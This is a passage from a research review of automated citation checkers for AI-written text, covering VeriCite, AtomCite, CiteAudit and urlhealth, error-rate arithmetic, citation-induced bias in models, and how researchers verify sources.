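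Some checkers shorten the process. The one in *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research and writes papers, uses the cited work's abstract to judge whether the work supports the claim. This avoids most downloads, but the checker can reject a claim whose evidence is in the body of the paper, or miss a limitation that appears only there.

*CompareDR* (2026) gives its judge stricter instructions. The judge must preserve a claim's dates, scale and qualifications, and must not accept a citation because a different source supports the claim. But the judge's output has no field for the cited source's own date or publisher, so the ferry blog could still pass.

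### Gains on real but wrong sources

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, October 2025) builds checking into the writing process. First, the writing model drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment model deletes any statement that the cited passages don't support. Next, the writing model reads each retrieved passage separately and, if the passage seems useful, answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and the software attaches the passage's number to those that pass. Finally, the writing model merges the surviving statements and their citations into one answer.

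Across five small open models and four sets of questions, the average combined score for citation recall and precision rose by 6 to 12 points over a system that cites while writing, and the answers stayed about as accurate. The search supplies all the passages, so the gains come from matching claims to real sources, not from catching invented ones. On one set of questions, removing the entailment checks cut the citation score from 77.7 to 68.9.

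These scores may be inflated. VeriCite checks statements with an entailment model called TRUE, and the ALCE benchmark, which defined the scores, normally uses the same model to calculate them. If Qian, Fan and colleagues kept that setting, any unsupported statement that TRUE wrongly accepted would also count as supported in the scores. Gao and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they selected answers by automatic score.

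VeriCite removes unsupported statements, but a checker can also look for a better source. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) does this for page citations in long documents. The system first checks a citation by reading only the cited page, as both text and image. If the citation fails, the system looks for support up to two pages either side. It then keeps the citation, changes the page number or removes the claim.

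The researchers planted errors in a set of 928 citations, leaving only 34% correct, and then tested the system on the set. After repair, 87% to 90% of the remaining citations were correct, and the system had kept about 92% of the correct claims. An earlier method that could change citations but not remove claims reached only 50%.

The system acted on at least 97% of the errors that models had made by themselves. But when it should have moved a citation to another page, it chose the right page only 51% to 59% of the time, so a repaired citation needs to be checked again.

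The page images mattered because text extraction can lose a table cell, a signature or a stamp. A version that read only extracted text wrongly flagged 44% to 49% of 450 citations that human annotators had confirmed as good, compared with 5% to 12% for the full system. These were difficult cases that an automatic test had mislabelled as errors, so both rates would probably be lower on ordinary citations.

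How to fix a citation depends on what is wrong with it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses a scale that includes "unrelated", "peripheral", "contradicted", "partially supported" and "accurate". An unrelated source needs replacing, while a partially supported claim may only need weaker wording.

### Gains on dead or invented references

Shi, Sun and colleagues released a citation checker and a benchmark in *CiteAudit* (February 2026). The checker uses several AI agents. One extracts the title, authors and other details from a reference. Others look for a matching record, first among references the system has already verified, then on the web and in scholarly databases. A judge agent compares the reference with what they find and labels it real or fake. The "fake" label also covers real papers cited with the wrong title or authors.

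Among references from real manuscripts, the checker caught 444 of 467 bad ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 good ones (5%). It doesn't test whether a paper supports the claim it's cited for, so the ophthalmology paper that a model cited for vaccine efficacy would pass if the citation gave its title and authors correctly.

The benchmark also includes a larger set in which the researchers introduced the errors themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that this larger set resembles the real one because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the bad references in both. But the larger set is a poor guide to false alarms. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the good references in the larger set and 47% of those in the real set. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 0% and 48%, respectively. The good references in the larger set came from official bibliographic records, and those in real manuscripts are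 presumably messier.

A checker that can only label references as real or fake will mislabel those it can't find. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) adds a third class for these unresolved cases.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) presents urlhealth, a tool that checks web links by requesting each address and looking up missing pages in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed. If not, the model probably invented the address. Across ten models, the paper classified 3% to 13% of the links as invented.

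Three models then used the urlhealth tool to correct their own links on 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links failed.

The results for GPT-5.1 are not entirely consistent. Another table in the paper lists 1.8% of the model's links as probably invented and 0.6% as dead, a total of 2.4%, compared with the headline figure of under 1%. That table may include links the model proposed and later dropped. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the three models' links, and of 600 such links checked in a real browser, 11% were dead.

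Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. Correcting links could even increase misattribution, because a model may replace a dead link with a working page on the same subject that doesn't contain the claim.

| System | Does it check that the source exists? | Does it read the source for support? | What happens to a bad citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| urlhealth | Yes | No | The writing model replaces the link |
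| CiteAudit | Yes, and compares its details | No | The system flags it |
| VeriCite | Unnecessary, since the search supplies the passages | Yes | The system deletes the statement |
| AtomCite | Unnecessary, since the user supplies the document | Yes | The system changes the page number or removes the claim |
| RefVerifier | Yes | Yes | A reviewer decides |

### What a checker's mistakes add up to

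Suppose a system writes 2,000 citations and 300 of them (15%) are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

- It flags 270 wrong citations and 85 good ones, so 270 ÷ 355 = 76% of its flags are right.
- It leaves 1,645 citations unflagged, of which 30 are wrong, or 1.8%.

CiteAudit performed similarly on real manuscripts, where 14% of the references were bad and 75% of its flags were right. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how often citations are wrong. If only 2% were wrong, the same checker would flag 36 wrong citations and 98 good ones, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

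The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every kind of error. But suppose the writer and the checker are the same model, and it remembers the ferry's old closing date. It may accept the blog for the same reason that it cited it. If 100 of the 300 wrong citations come from shared mistakes like this, and the checker misses all of them, the result is much worse:

| | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot |
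|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations caught | 270 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Good citations wrongly flagged | 85 of 1,700 | 85 of 1,700 |
| Flags that are right | 76% | 68% |
| Unflagged citations that are still wrong | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Running the checker again would hardly help, because it would miss the same 100 citations. A checker that leaves out a step also misses the same citations on every run. If those 100 citations were to outdated pages, a checker that never tested dates would miss them, however well it judged whether the pages supported the claims.

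VeriCite provides some evidence for this concern. On 200 questions, the citation score was 80.1 when a separate entailment model did the checking and 73.0 when Llama-3-8B checked its own writing. However, Llama may simply be a worse judge, and the checker and grader may overlap, which would favour the entailment model. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 79.2.

Using a checker from another company may not remove the blind spot either. Ding and colleagues compared models from two companies and found that the models agreed with each other much more than with people.

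### Whether a citation sways the model

A model may judge a claim differently just because the claim comes with a citation. Two studies tested this by asking models to respond to claims, though neither tested a dedicated citation checker.

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduces FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims presented alone or with an invented attribution, such as "Experts at The Lancet Medical Journal claim that". Adding a randomly chosen attribution raised the share of GPT-4o mini's responses containing false information from 24% to 64%. The share rose by 15 percentage points for Falcon-7B and 19 for Mistral-7B.

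The true effect may be smaller. GPT-4.1 labelled the responses, and it was only 75.2% accurate on a standard test of this task. It also marked some responses as false because the citation was implausible, which could only happen to responses with citations. In another case, it accepted a response's false claim, credited to the *Wall Street Journal*, that the Golden State Warriors play only in California.

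*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) used a more complete design, AuthorityBench, which paired both true and false claims with both real and invented citations and tested seven models. On false claims, an invented citation made three models less accurate, by up to 4.6 points, and three more accurate, by 6.5 to 13.9 points, while the seventh hardly changed. A citation therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to accept a false claim.

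Invented citations made all seven models less accurate on true claims, by 3 to 22 points, and real citations made six of them less accurate. Some models may have been objecting to the invented citation rather than the claim, which would be reasonable, but the judge gave each response a single label, so the labels don't separate the two. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

The comparison between real and invented citations is weakest for general knowledge, because the researchers took the real citations for that category from other fields, so these were genuine sources attached to the wrong claims.

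The paper also seems to contain a misattribution. It credits a 2026 paper by Dassen and colleagues with finding that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but that figure almost certainly comes from the earlier planting experiment by Wallat and colleagues. If Dassen and colleagues quoted the figure, a checker could find it in their paper and pass the citation. To catch the error, the checker would also have to check who did the experiment.

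A checker could judge the claim against the passage with the author and publisher hidden, to reduce any influence the citation has on its judgment. It could then use those details separately to check where the passage came from.

### How people check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for their own work. Each spent half an hour on a task while thinking aloud. Six postponed checking until they needed to use the information, for example in a thesis. Six noticed errors and let them pass. One of them saw that ChatGPT had written "GPT-4" instead of "GPT-4V", but decided it didn't matter for the task.

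People often checked because something conflicted with what they already knew. They checked parts of the summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One participant confirmed a quotation and then accepted the next two without checking them. Some cited papers had relevant titles but did not support the claim.

Even people who opened the source had trouble finding the passage. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" without success, then found the passage by searching for "mind perception". Text searches failed for others because the model had reworded the source. The tools only occasionally gave an exact location, such as a page number.

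The study is too small to show how common these habits are, and all the participants were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who probably check more than most readers do. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 68% of 94 researchers disagreed that it was acceptable to cite a paper from an AI summary without reading the original, and 14% agreed. But the survey didn't measure whether they actually did this.

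Automatic verdicts may also affect what people check. The 11 reviewers who tried RefVerifier were very willing to recheck a "not supported" verdict, with a median answer of 7 out of 7. A false alarm may therefore take a reviewer a few minutes to recheck, while a bad citation that the checker passes may get no further attention.

### Showing the passage, date and origin

*SemanticCite* (2025) notes that an ordinary citation points to a whole paper and leaves the reader to find the relevant part. Showing the exact passage saves that work. In Slobodkin and colleagues' study, short citations roughly halved the checking time.

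Putting the evidence on the same screen may encourage people to check it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged an AI system's output and could open the evidence without leaving the screen. About two-thirds opened all of it, and they judged the output successfully whichever type of explanation they received. But the experiment had asked them to judge the output, so ordinary readers may open much less.

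*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts supporting and contradicting excerpts beside an AI answer. In a lab study, readers took away more depth from the sources with this system than with standard citations and a tool for questioning documents. The study doesn't show how many misattributions readers would catch.

None of these studies tested whether showing a source's date or publisher helps. These details should matter most when the passage itself looks convincing. A resident who sees the exact words of the old Eastmere advice to boil tap water could trust it more, unless the screen also gives its date. An experiment could give readers a mix of good and misattributed citations, show some readers only the passage and others its date and publisher as well, and count how many citations of each kind each group rejects.
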